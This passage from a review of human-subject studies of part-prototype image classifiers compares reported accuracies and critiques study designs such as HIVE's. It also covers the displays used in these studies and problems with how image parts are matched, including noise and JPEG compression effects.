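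For ProtoPNet, the four explanations were for the four species the model ranked highest. Participants picked the correct explanation 54.5% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. The figure was 71.2% for GradCAM, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. All results are for photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly.

For GradCAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also tested photographs that the classifier had labeled wrongly, showing participants the explanations for the classifier's three highest-ranked species and for the true species. Participants' accuracy fell to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet. The researchers did not run this test for the two prototype models, in ProtoPNet's case because its explanations were complex. For the same reason, they cut the number of photographs in the ProtoPNet studies from ten to four. Each participant still saw well over 100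 pairs of image parts, each with its own similarity rating, and the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for GradCAM.

Because the test used only correct predictions, the 54.5% does not measure whether participants can notice the classifier's errors, the ability that matters most in practice. When the classifier is right, the correct species is also the one whose prototypes match the photograph best according to the model, so a participant can succeed by picking the explanation with the strongest matches.

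Tomczyk and colleagues included wrong predictions in their pilot study. Their 33 participants worked with four kinds of explanation. One came from ProtoViT, a part-prototype model built on a vision transformer, and another from the researchers' own IsoPartFormer, which matches each part of the bird to the same part in a training image. In each task, every participant saw three photographs per method, which gave 99 answers per method.

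| Explanation | Four-way choice, classifier right | Four-way choice, classifier wrong | Accept-or-reject, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 54.0% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| IsoPartFormer | 57.1% | 30.0% | 53.4% |
| GradCAM | 49.0% | 32.0% | 64.6% |

With ProtoViT, participants found the true species 54.0% of the time when the classifier was right, almost the same as with ProtoPNet in HIVE. When it was wrong, they did no better than chance, even though the instructions had warned them that the model's prediction is not always the true species. Each of these rates is based on about 50 answers and could be off by ten points or more, but a drop of nearly 30 points is unlikely to be noise alone. It suggests that HIVE's score for ProtoPNet would also have fallen sharply on wrong predictions.

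The pilot also casts doubt on HIVE's ranking of the methods. In HIVE, GradCAM scored 17 points higher than ProtoPNet in the four-way task and seven points lower in the accept-or-reject task. In the pilot, GradCAM scored five points lower than ProtoViT in the four-way task when the classifier was right and ten points higher in the accept-or-reject task. The pilot's margins of error are wide, and it tested ProtoViT rather than ProtoPNet, but together the two studies do not support a general ranking of heatmaps and part-prototypes.

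HIVE's heatmap display may have helped GradCAM in the four-way task. Kim and colleagues scaled the colors of the four heatmaps together, so a heatmap with stronger activation looked stronger. Participants could use this as a clue to the species the classifier favored. ProtoPNet's similarity scores would have given a comparable clue, but the researchers had removed them.

### ProtoTree's low score

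In the four-way task for ProtoTree, participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and then decided whether the prototype at each of these nodes was present in the photograph. Their two yes-or-no answers led to one of four leaves, and thus to one of four predictions. For the other methods, participants compared four complete explanations. A score of 33.8% on the ProtoTree task would correspond to answering each question correctly about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34.

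These answers directly test whether people match prototypes to images as the model does. Suppose that a prototype shows a black stripe near the eye and that ProtoTree treats it as absent because the similarity is 0.45, just under the threshold of 0.5. A participant who thinks the photograph does show such a stripe takes a different branch from the model and ends at a different species, even if the participant is right about the stripe. The 33.8% therefore measures agreement with ProtoTree's decisions on images it classified correctly. It is not comparable with ProtoPNet's 54.5%, because ProtoPNet's participants could weigh many pairs against each other, so one odd match did not decide the answer.

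To check whether participants could read a decision tree, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea with a small tree that sorts pictures of fruit by three questions. They walked participants through one example and then gave them two exercises, with feedback after each answer. Participants got 86.5% of these exercises right, so unfamiliarity with decision trees cannot explain most of the poor results. However, people who can follow three questions about fruit may still lose track on a longer path of questions about feathers.

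The paper also considers whether the accept-or-reject task suited ProtoTree. In the original version, people rated the similarity at each step of the path, which ignores that a single wrong turn can send the image to the wrong leaf. In a second version, 50 new participants instead picked the first step they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 53.6% in the original version, and neither result differs significantly from 50%. (The two rates the paper gives for the original version average 51.6%, not the 53.6% it reports.) Asking about the tree's structure therefore did not help people recognize wrong predictions.

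To find a faulty step in either version, a person has to be able to tell whether the part on the screen matches the part in the photograph on the features that distinguish the species. A lay person may agree with a step because both birds have a dark wing, without knowing that the shade or the pattern of the bars separates one species from another.

### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues, who designed their own tests of part-prototype models, criticize HIVE for its small scale, with only two part-prototype models and one dataset. They also criticize the ratings, the boxes around the image parts, the grouping of prototypes by species and the missing scores. Kim and colleagues themselves list the sample of 50 people per study, the lack of bird experts and the lack of a realistic setting as limitations.

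Davoodi and colleagues argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people attach different meanings to options such as "somewhat similar". This affects HIVE's comparison of human and model similarity ratings, and its average confidence ratings. It barely affects the acceptance rates, which depend only on whether an answer fell in the upper or lower half of the scale, and does not affect the four-way task, in which people chose a species. The ratings could still have influenced the results indirectly, because participants had to inspect every pair before giving their verdict, which is more care than most users would take.

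The criticism of the boxes applies to both models. HIVE marked each image part with a rectangular box, as the original displays did, and a box can hide a match with the background. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the area where the activation exceeded 70%. With such an outline, HIVE's participants might have noticed when a match lay on a branch, and rejected more predictions. But the boxes cannot be the main reason for HIVE's high overtrust, because participants also accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions explained with GradCAM and 57.6% of those explained with BagNet, which both used heatmaps without boxes.

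Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE splits the prototypes by species, whereas a part-prototype model typically compares the photograph with all of its prototypes at once. Kim and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that nobody can review explanations for 200 species. The split distorts little for ProtoPNet, because the score of a species comes almost entirely from its own prototypes, so participants in the four-way task saw most of the evidence that decided among the four species. The objection would be stronger for ProtoPool, a later model in which several species share a prototype, but HIVE did not test it.

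Removing the similarity scores matters more, because ProtoPNet adds them up to reach its decision. A participant who sees ten pairs without scores cannot tell that one strong match outweighed several weak ones. In the accept-or-reject task, a low total might have warned participants that a prediction was doubtful, much as a low confidence score might. HIVE's finding that participants rejected 46.4% of incorrect predictions therefore applies to ProtoPNet's matched image parts alone, and people who see the complete explanation might do better or worse.

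Showing the scores would have caused a different problem in the four-way task. The model had correctly classified all of the ProtoPNet photographs in that task, so the species with the highest total was always the right answer. Participants could have scored 100% by comparing the four totals, without looking at the photographs. In Davoodi and colleagues' test, people did see relative activation values and a number for each prototype's species, and they could nearly always name the species that ProtoPNet had chosen. But people can identify the model's prediction without being able to tell whether it is right.

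Kim and colleagues had a good reason to hide the scores, because they wanted to know whether people can judge the matches for themselves. But hiding the scores weakens one of their comparisons, between ProtoPNet's 54.5% and GradCAM's 71.2%, since only the GradCAM display preserved the relative strength of the evidence.

Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE's tests of ProtoTree adequate because participants followed the same tree structure as the model, so they left ProtoTree out of their own test of the decision process. They add that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable. This is true of the fruit tree, but people who saw ProtoTree's explanations of birds could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

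HIVE can also be criticized for using the species label to measure prototype quality, although nothing indicates that participants could tell the 200 bird species apart. HIVE relies on this lack of knowledge, but the same lack makes a low score hard to interpret. The prototype may show an irrelevant patch, or it may show the right feature while the participant cannot see how it differs from the same feature in a related species. HIVE's results do not separate these two causes.

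### EPIC and InfoDisent

Two later methods produce part-prototype explanations for existing networks. The last feature grid of a network such as ResNet-50 has many channels, each of which responds more strongly to some visual features than to others. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) recombines these channels so that each new channel responds to a single feature, such as a red patch or a certain texture. The prototype for a channel consists of the five training images that activate it most, with a yellow box around the relevant part. InfoDisent also trains a new output layer, which changes the network's predictions.

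Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, avoid this change. They multiply the channels by an invertible matrix and the output layer's weights by the inverse of that matrix. The two operations cancel, so the network's predictions stay the same. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with EPIC keeps its accuracy of 80.8%, while InfoDisent reaches 67.8%. The explanation for a photograph shows the channels that contributed most to the predicted class.

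Both groups ran accept-or-reject studies modeled on HIVE. They recruited 60 people per dataset on Clickworker, another platform for paid online tasks, and gave each person 20 questions. In the EPIC study, the four answers ranged from "fairly confident" that the model was correct to "fairly confident" that it was incorrect.

| Method | CUB: correct accepted | CUB: wrong rejected | ImageNet: correct accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected |
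|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 61.1% | 29.4% | 63.7% | 44.7% |
| InfoDisent | 80.7% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 55.3% |

On CUB, participants who saw EPIC's explanations accepted 70.6% of the wrong predictions and 61.1% of the correct ones. Their balanced accuracy was 45.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Borycki and colleagues describe participants' difficulty in spotting wrong predictions as consistent with findings for other methods. In HIVE, however, participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones with every method, though only slightly more often with ProtoTree.

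One possible cause is how EPIC selects its prototypes. It searches the whole training set for the images that activate a channel most, whatever their species. If a channel responds to streaked brown feathers, the five images may show several kinds of sparrow, all of which resemble the photograph. A participant then sees a good match but learns little about which sparrow is in the photograph. ProtoPNet's prototypes, by contrast, come from the predicted species. But InfoDisent also draws its prototypes from the whole training set, and its participants did much better on CUB, so the selection method cannot be the full explanation.

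The reversal could also be partly due to chance. Borycki and colleagues drew the photographs at random from the test set and do not state how many predictions were wrong. If half were wrong, there would be about 600 answers each for correct and wrong predictions, and a gap of 9.5 points would be hard to attribute to chance. If wrong predictions were as rare as in ordinary use, the 29.4% would be based on far fewer answers.

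InfoDisent's participants did better, with a balanced accuracy of 61.7% on CUB and 57.8% on ImageNet. They accepted 57.3% of the wrong predictions on CUB and 44.7% on ImageNet, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Struski and colleagues' conclusion that participants were significantly less overconfident than random guessing therefore holds for ImageNet but not for CUB.

Both papers list HIVE's results for ProtoPNet and GradCAM next to their own, and Borycki and colleagues also repeat the InfoDisent figures. Neither group reran the HIVE methods, so the figures come from different platforms, classifiers and photographs, and a difference of a few points between two methods means little. The standard deviations in the EPIC paper are not comparable with HIVE's either. Those for CUB, 0.487 and 0.456, describe single yes-or-no answers, while HIVE's describe differences between people.

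To keep out careless participants, Borycki and colleagues discarded everyone who gave the same answer to all 20 questions and recruited others until they had 60 valid responses per dataset. This rule also removed anyone who sincerely chose "fairly confident that the model is correct" every time. Because it excluded the people with the most extreme overtrust, the 70.6% may be an underestimate.

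## Experiments that ask people to predict the model's answer

The model-prediction task rests on the idea that people who understand how a model reached its answer should be able to tell what the answer was. Researchers have used the task with part-prototypes since 2023, and participants' accuracy has ranged from chance to 96%. Much of this variation is probably because some displays showed scores and class numbers alongside the pictures.

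### The two-way task

In *This Looks Like Those*, Chiyu Ma and colleagues drew ten photographs at random from the CUB test set and found the two species that the model ranked highest for each one. Participants saw the photograph and an explanation for each species, without the probabilities, and chose the species they thought the model had predicted, so chance accuracy was 50%. One group saw explanations from ProtoPNet, and another saw those from ProtoConcepts, Ma and colleagues' modification of it.

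ProtoConcepts addresses an ambiguity in ProtoPNet's display. ProtoPNet shows one picture for each prototype, so people cannot tell which property of the picture the model is matching. If the picture shows a hummingbird's red throat, the model may be responding to the color, the texture of the feathers or the border between throat and breast. In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the space of patch embeddings, with center *c<sub>j</sub>* and radius *r<sub>j</sub>*. Every training patch inside the ball can serve as a picture of the prototype. The similarity score has the same form as in ProtoPNet, but it stops rising once a patch is close enough to the center:

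$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \min\left( \log \frac{\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \; \log \frac{r_j + 1}{r_j + \epsilon} \right)$$

If *r<sub>j</sub>* is 0.5 and ε is 0.0001, the highest possible score is 1.10. Patches at squared distances of 0.4 and 0.1 would score 1.25 and 2.40 in ProtoPNet, but both score 1.10 in ProtoConcepts. The model treats them as equally good matches, and people can look for what the pictures have in common. In one of the paper's examples, ProtoPNet's single picture suggested that the model had recognized a male ruby-throated hummingbird by its red throat. The several pictures from ProtoConcepts suggested that the model had used the gray head and its transition to the body instead.

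About 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took each survey. They correctly guessed the model's choice 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which is not significantly better than chance, and 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, a significant improvement. The paper gives ranges of ±5.2 and ±5.4 points and describes them as 1.96 standard deviations, but they must be 1.96 standard errors, because the scores of people guessing at random on ten questions would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. The true average for ProtoPNet therefore probably lies between 46% and 57% for these ten photographs, but it could differ for others.

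The ProtoPNet result is hard to reconcile with HIVE, where participants picked the right species out of four 54.5% of the time. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three species, they would have chosen the right species over any one of the others about 78% of the time. Two differences may explain the gap. HIVE used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, while Ma and colleagues chose theirs at random. HIVE's participants also had to rate the similarity of every pair of image parts before choosing a species, which made them look closely.

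### Separating color from shape

A picture of a prototype leaves some properties ambiguous, including color. PIP-Net, a 2023 model from the group behind ProtoTree, shows several training patches for each prototype, but people still cannot see how much the model relies on color. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2024) shifted the hues of the CUB photographs but kept the brightness, and PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%.

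LucidPPN has one network that processes only a grayscale image and another that processes color. For each prototype, the display shows five gray patches for shape and texture, a bar of typical colors, and five patches in full color. Each prototype also corresponds to a part of the bird, so a participant can compare the head prototypes of two species. A species' score is the average of how well its parts match.

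Pach and colleagues gave ten two-way questions to each of 60 people on Clickworker, half of them with PIP-Net's explanations and half with LucidPPN's. Participants guessed the model's choice correctly 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net and 67.9% with LucidPPN, both significantly above chance. The difference between the two is less certain, because the reported p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

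Even if the difference is real, the separation of color may not be the cause. LucidPPN's explanations always showed four prototypes for each species, while PIP-Net's showed between one and four, averaging about three. LucidPPN's participants therefore had more evidence and could compare the same parts across species.

The study also used only photographs that both models had classified correctly. The model's choice was therefore always the true species, and a participant could predict it by choosing the species whose pictures looked most like the bird, without thinking about the model.

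### InfoDisent and EPIC

Struski and colleagues (InfoDisent) and Borycki and colleagues (EPIC) also ran two-way studies of the same size as their accept-or-reject studies, again with randomly drawn photographs. Participants saw explanations for the two most probable classes and had to say which one the model had predicted. With InfoDisent, they gave 776 correct answers out of 1,200 on CUB (64.7%) and 712 out of 1,200 on ImageNet (59.3%). With EPIC, they were correct 55% of the time on CUB and 56.8% on ImageNet. All four results are significantly above chance.

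InfoDisent's participants did worse on ImageNet, which is surprising because many of its objects are familiar. Recognizing the object may have misled them when the model was wrong. If the model mistakes a hen for a partridge, a participant who recognizes the hen and picks the hen explanation gets the question wrong. With a ResNet-50, InfoDisent mislabels about a third of the ImageNet photographs, so such cases could be common.

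EPIC may score lower on CUB because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, which is also its main advantage. An ordinary network bases its decision on many channels, and EPIC displays only the few that contributed most. InfoDisent replaces the last part of the network with one that uses only the strongest positive and the strongest negative response in each channel and allows no negative weights in the output layer. Struski and colleagues found that far fewer channels then account for 95% of the evidence for a class, so the displayed channels probably cover more of the decision in InfoDisent than in EPIC.

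In both methods, related species can also share channels, so the explanations for two sparrow species may contain some of the same pictures. Participants can't see for which species those channels have more weight.

### How much the scores show

The table lists the CUB results with approximate 95% margins, taken from the papers or calculated from their figures. The margins include uncertainty from the limited number of answers but not from the choice of photographs.

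| Method | What the display showed for a prototype | Participants | Correct guesses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | One training patch | About 50 | 51.5% | ±5 points |
| ProtoConcepts | Several training patches | About 50 | 62.1% | ±5 points |
| PIP-Net | Several training patches | 30 | 60.0% | ±7 points |
| LucidPPN | Gray patches, color bar, color patches | 30 | 67.9% | ±6 points |
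| InfoDisent | Five training images with the part in a box | 60 | 64.7% | ±3 points |
| EPIC | Five training images with the part in a box | 60 | 55% | ±4 points |

The EPIC paper prints these six results side by side, but they come from different studies, except that ProtoPNet was tested with ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net with LucidPPN. The ranges for LucidPPN, InfoDisent, ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net overlap, so the table does not show which of the four is best. The only display with a single picture for each prototype was also the only one where participants scored at chance level, which suggests that several pictures help more than one.

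The best score, about 68% for LucidPPN's participants, is still modest. A participant who knew the answer to 36% of the questions and flipped a coin for the rest would score about the same. The equivalent share is 10% for EPIC and 3% for ProtoPNet.

A high score would not prove that people understood the model either. An ornithologist could ignore the explanations and always pick the true species when it was one of the two options. On randomly drawn CUB photographs, this person would agree with the model whenever it was right, which is about 80% of the time for ProtoPNet. None of the four papers reports separate results for photographs that the model got wrong, which would be needed to rule this out.

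### ProDG

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) is a successor to EPIC for when the training images are unavailable, as with confidential medical data. It uses an image generator to create the prototypes. Much like EPIC, it first rotates the network's channels in a way that leaves the predictions unchanged. For each channel, it then searches for a prompt that makes the generator produce images that activate that channel strongly and the others weakly. The search starts from the name of a class that already activates the channel.

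In the user study, participants saw two explanations for a photograph, one from a search that started from the names of strongly activated classes and one from a search that started from random class names. On ImageNet, participants chose the first kind 73% of the time. They did so less often on CUB, and the paper attributes this to how similar the species in CUB look.

The ProDG paper lists its 73% next to EPIC's 57% and InfoDisent's 59%, but those two figures come from a task that used the model's top two classes. That task is harder because the model's second choice usually resembles its first, whereas prototypes that start from a random class may look nothing like the photograph. ProDG's participants also chose which explanation matched the photograph better, rather than predicting the model's answer.

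The paper does not report how many people took part. Each person judged three ImageNet photographs, and the p-value of 0.00003 would fit 60 to 80 answers, or 20 to 30 people. Participants were unpaid and filled in an online form without a time limit.

### Ten prototypes with class numbers

Davoodi and colleagues obtained much higher scores with a different display. They trained five part-prototype models on CUB, a set of car photographs and a seven-class subset of ImageNet with dogs, cats, foxes and wolves. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the photograph and the ten prototypes it activated most, sorted by strength. Each prototype came with the matching region of the photograph, a class number and a confidence score, which was its activation as a percentage of the strongest prototype's. Participants then gave the number of the class they thought the model had chosen.

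| Model | Model's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 92.86% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 85.40% |
| ProtoPool | 48.77% |

Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people can understand the decision process of every model they tested except ProtoPool. For ProtoPNet, this seems to contradict the 51.5% result from the two-way task, but their participants could have found the answer without looking at the pictures.

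The relative confidences are ProtoPNet's similarity scores on a different scale, and the model classifies an image by adding up these scores for each class. The table below gives an invented example of a display with ten prototypes from three classes.

| Class number | Relative confidence of its prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100%, 93%, 88%, 81%, 70% | 432% |
| 27 | 96%, 85%, 74% | 255% |
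| 91 | 79%, 66% | 145% |

If the weights were roughly equal, a ProtoPNet that used only these ten prototypes would predict class 14. A participant can get the same answer by adding up the percentages, or just by noticing that class 14 appears most often.

The selection of photographs made this shortcut even more reliable. Davoodi and colleagues checked whether each model would reach the same decision with only its ten most activated prototypes, and dropped every photograph for which it would not. The ten prototypes on the screen were therefore enough to determine the answer. This filter was reasonable because an explanation that leaves out decisive evidence cannot show people how the model decided, but it means that the 96% applies only to decisions that ten prototypes can explain.

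The instructions also told participants to look at the class numbers and explained that the model's choice depended on how similar and how frequent the prototypes were. Participants earned a reward only if they did sufficiently better than chance, which gave them a good reason to count.

It is not certain that participants chose the class by using the scores or counting the class numbers, because no group saw the numbers without the pictures. But in another experiment in the same paper, people found only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches similar, so visual similarity alone is unlikely to have led participants to the right class 96% of the time. The two-way task showed neither scores nor competing class numbers. This difference most likely explains the gap between 96% and 51.5%, although the two studies also used different datasets and selected photographs differently.

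The display is defensible because the model adds up scores by class, and Davoodi and colleagues wanted people to have the information that the model uses. The experiment shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final step when they see its inputs, but it leaves open whether they can tell why the model gave a match a high score.

ProtoPool's participants had a harder tally to make. Because its classes share prototypes, the display listed the three classes most closely associated with each prototype. Ten prototypes therefore came with 30 class numbers, and several classes could appear equally often. Participants had many more than two classes to choose from, so their accuracy of 48.77% was far above chance. This figure does not mean that they did worse than ProtoPNet's participants did in the two-way task.

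The filter also favored ProtoPool. On CUB, only 12% of its decisions stayed the same with ten of its 202 prototypes, and only 39% with 100. Participants therefore saw only the small share of its decisions that are easiest to explain, and would probably have been less accurate on the rest.

### Nearest examples

There is little comparable evidence for nearest examples. In the two closest studies, which used images of digits, people judged whether a label was correct instead of guessing it.

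In 2021, Eoin Kenny and colleagues studied how explanations and error rates affect people's judgments of a classifier for handwritten digits. To find training images that resembled the input in the features that mattered for the decision, they multiplied each feature of an image by its weight for the predicted digit and compared the results. If the input has the features (2, 3, 1) and the weights are (4, 0, 2), the result is (8, 0, 2). A training image with the features (2, 9, 1) gives the same result and counts as a perfect match, because the two images differ only in a feature that doesn't affect the decision.

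Ford and Keane describe nearest-example explanations as promising for familiar images, but say that people without expertise had trouble with them in their earlier study, which used less familiar images. Their 2025 experiment with Kannada digits compared nearest examples, the baseline, with typical examples of the predicted digit. Participants judged 65% of the labels correctly and 21% incorrectly with the nearest examples, and 70% correctly and 17% incorrectly with the typical ones. The choice of examples made no significant difference to their trust in the system or their satisfaction with it.

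Ford and Keane gave every group examples, so their experiment cannot show whether the nearest examples helped. They also picked six digits that the classifier often confused, which made the task harder than ordinary use.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people to predict the decisions of a system driving a simulated race car. One group of 25 people saw typical driving situations for each action, such as accelerating, and another group of 25 saw no explanation. The test included ordinary situations and ones unlike those in the system's training. The examples helped people foresee failures but did not make them more confident overall. The system chose driving actions rather than classifying images, so the result may not apply to image classifiers.

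The usual nearest-example display gives away the answer that participants are supposed to predict. If all five images show Western Gulls, the model's label is Western Gull. If the display shows all 20 neighbors with their class numbers, people can count the votes, much as they could with ProtoPNet's numbered prototypes. The two-way task would avoid this problem if participants saw the closest training images from each of the model's top two classes, without vote counts, and guessed which class the model chose. Researchers could then compare whole images with image parts, using the same photographs and the same classifier. None of the two-way studies included a group that saw nearest examples.

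## Experiments that compare human and model judgments of similarity

A part-prototype explanation makes sense only to people who agree that the image parts it matches look alike. Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally show the same thing. In their examples, one prototype matched the heads of black-footed albatrosses and another the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They did not test this claim with participants, but in later studies that did, people often saw no resemblance between parts that the model had matched.

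### HIVE's similarity ratings

Participants in HIVE rated the similarity of each pair of image parts from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar) without seeing the model's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between the ratings and the model's scores, which means the scores account for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

The correlation of 0.06 may be low partly because ProtoTree's scores can be very close together. *This looks like what?* reproduces an example from HIVE in which the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993, although the matched parts may look quite different to people. Such a narrow range lowers the correlation with human ratings, whatever people think of the matches. But a path through the tree can also contain parts that the model treats as absent, with scores below 0.5. If people judged similarity as the model does, they would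 have rated those parts clearly lower, and the correlation would probably have been much higher.

ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable from one photograph to the next, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of values. It was −0.25 in the four-way choice task and −0.52 in the accept-or-reject task. A negative value must indicate agreement between people and the model here, although it would normally mean that people saw the least similarity in the model's best matches. The paper's evidence for a gap between people and the model is that there was "no significant negative correlation". Kim and colleagues probably ranked the model's matches from 1 for the most similar, while the human scale gives the most similar pairs a 4, so low ranks go with high ratings when people and the model agree.

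Both correlations therefore lean toward agreement, but neither is significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). These p-values are consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, perhaps the average rating at each of ten ranks. With ten points, a rank correlation must reach about −0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. HIVE's evidence for a gap between human and model judgments of similarity is much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

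The ratings were consistent with the participants' own decisions. *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports that ProtoPNet's pairs averaged 2.9 for species that participants judged correct, and 2.0 or 2.1, depending on the task, for species they rejected. For ProtoTree, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. Even the highest average was slightly below 3, which stood for "somewhat similar". Kim and colleagues infer from this pattern that participants understood how the models reason. Participants seem to have followed the intended procedure of choosing the species with the most similar parts, but used their own sense of similarity.

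### Clear prototypes and poor matches

Because they distrusted rating scales, Davoodi and colleagues asked people to choose between pictures. In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different models, each outlined in its training photograph, and picked the better one. A good prototype was supposed to outline only a part that helps to identify the animal or car. In another experiment, participants saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region of a photograph that the model had matched to it. They picked the match whose prototype and region were closer in meaning.

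Each experiment had one version that forced a choice and another that also offered "both" and "none". The second version showed how many prototypes or matches people found acceptable at all. Participants had to pass a test of seven comparisons without a mistake, and two of every ten comparisons in the main task were checks with known answers.

The experiments covered six part-prototype models on birds, cars and the small set of ImageNet animals. They also included ACE, a method that cuts training images into segments and groups the segments that a standard network represents similarly. ACE does not classify images, so its matches were pairs of segments from the same group.

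| Method | Prototypes acceptable | Matches similar | Matches preferred in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 71.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | 51.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 46.1% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | 22.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |

People accepted more than half of every method's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. Davoodi and colleagues tested matches for the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. Participants didn't need to know anything about birds to judge them. For example, the instructions illustrated a bad match with a face paired with a cat's paws.

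A clear prototype did not guarantee a good match. ProtoTree's prototypes were far more acceptable than ProtoPNet's, but its matches were less acceptable. SPARROW's prototypes ranked last, although the method was designed to make prototypes more coherent.

The models mostly differ little in match quality. The 1,984 comparisons give each model roughly 570 judgments, so chance could shift a rate by about four percentage points. TesNet and ProtoPNet came first and second in both versions, but SPARROW rose from sixth in the forced choice to third when people could answer "both" or "none". Answers may also have depended on which other model's match was shown. Participants accepted 53% of TesNet's matches when shown next to ProtoTree's, but only 31% next to SPARROW's.

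The study also does not report how often people would accept pairs chosen by another person, such as the heads of two birds of the same species. Without this upper reference point, it is unclear how far TesNet's 43% is from the best possible result.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, tested whether people could identify a class from its prototypes, with no photograph to match. In a task based on the game *Guess Who?*, 15 people saw the prototypes for one of ten everyday classes, such as toaster, mosque or snowmobile. They named the right class 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree, compared with 10% expected by chance.

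The participants were then told the class and judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Everyone said yes for only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's. ProtoPNet could still reach 98% with so many weak prototypes because one good picture is enough to identify a class. For example, two of its ten snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle.

Participants answered different questions in this study than in the one by Davoodi and colleagues, so ProtoTree's poor result here does not necessarily contradict the 89.6% found there. A wing is an acceptable part of a bird or an airplane, but it does not help anyone think of a snowmobile. The early prototypes on a ProtoTree path also often come from unrelated objects. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that one would almost mistake the prototypes on their snowmobile path for those of an airplane until the last one,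 which shows snow.

Participants in the study also judged whether prototypes repeated one another, but their answers are hard to interpret. They often marked irrelevant prototypes as "not redundant", so a high score could mean that the prototypes were either varied or irrelevant.

### Why a model matches parts that look different

When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues inspected ProtoPNet themselves, they found a snowmobile prototype that shows the skis, which are easy to recognize. In test photographs, however, the model matched this prototype to wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle.

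ProtoPNet measures how close a patch is to a prototype using the network's own features, which change during training. If skis and tracks both indicate a snowmobile, the network can lower its error by giving them similar features. Training does not check whether the two parts look alike to people, so they can be close in the network's features even if people see them as different.

The model can also classify an image correctly without a close match, as long as the other classes match less closely. Suppose a ProtoPNet has one prototype for wolves, which shows an ear, and one for foxes. In a photograph of a wolf, the patch closest to the wolf prototype is the snout, at a squared distance of 0.9, and the patch closest to the fox prototype is at 1.6. ProtoPNet's formula converts these invented distances to similarities of 0.75 and 0.49, so the model correctly predicts a wolf. However, the explanation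 pairs a snout with an ear, and both similarities are far below the 9.21 of a perfect match.

Davoodi and colleagues found a real case of this. They trained TesNet on their seven ImageNet classes with only one prototype per class. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Using fewer prototypes shortens an explanation, but each prototype then has to cover everything that sets its class apart. Davoodi and colleagues advise looking at several of the top prototypes together, since the strongest one may be unclear or badly matched while others explain the decision better.

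Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a model can give high similarity scores to image parts that look very different. They had no participants and judged by eye how the images looked. In one experiment, they added noise to bird photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range. People cannot see such noise, but it made the model match a prototype of a head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received. The model still predicted the correct species.

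The next test was to move any of the five strongest matches on each of 200 photographs. This succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0% with another. Training the models to resist such noise lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced classification accuracy by about 20 points.

Someone has to design that noise, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary matches go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to everyday conditions. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 CUB species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. The trained models classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when these had the same mix of compression. On the uncompressed originals, which look nearly identical to a person, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%,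 and similarity scores for the same bird parts dropped sharply. The explanation highlighted a part of the bird but did not show that traces of compression had contributed to the match. Randomly compressing training images from every species largely removed the drop in accuracy, though some similarity scores remained erratic.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's decisions are usually understandable, and that people easily notice flawed explanations of birds. They worry more about medical images, where people have less intuition about what should look alike, and clinicians have complained about poor matches. Hoffmann and colleagues may be too confident about birds, because when Kim and colleagues used a ProtoPNet from the Hoffmann paper, participants accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

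### Whether newer models match parts better

*PIP-Net* (2023) claims to close the "semantic gap" between the network's features and the visible image. As evidence, it reports that its prototypes correspond to object parts that people had labeled in the photographs. This check is useful, but people may still be unsure what the model is matching even when a prototype falls on the right body part.

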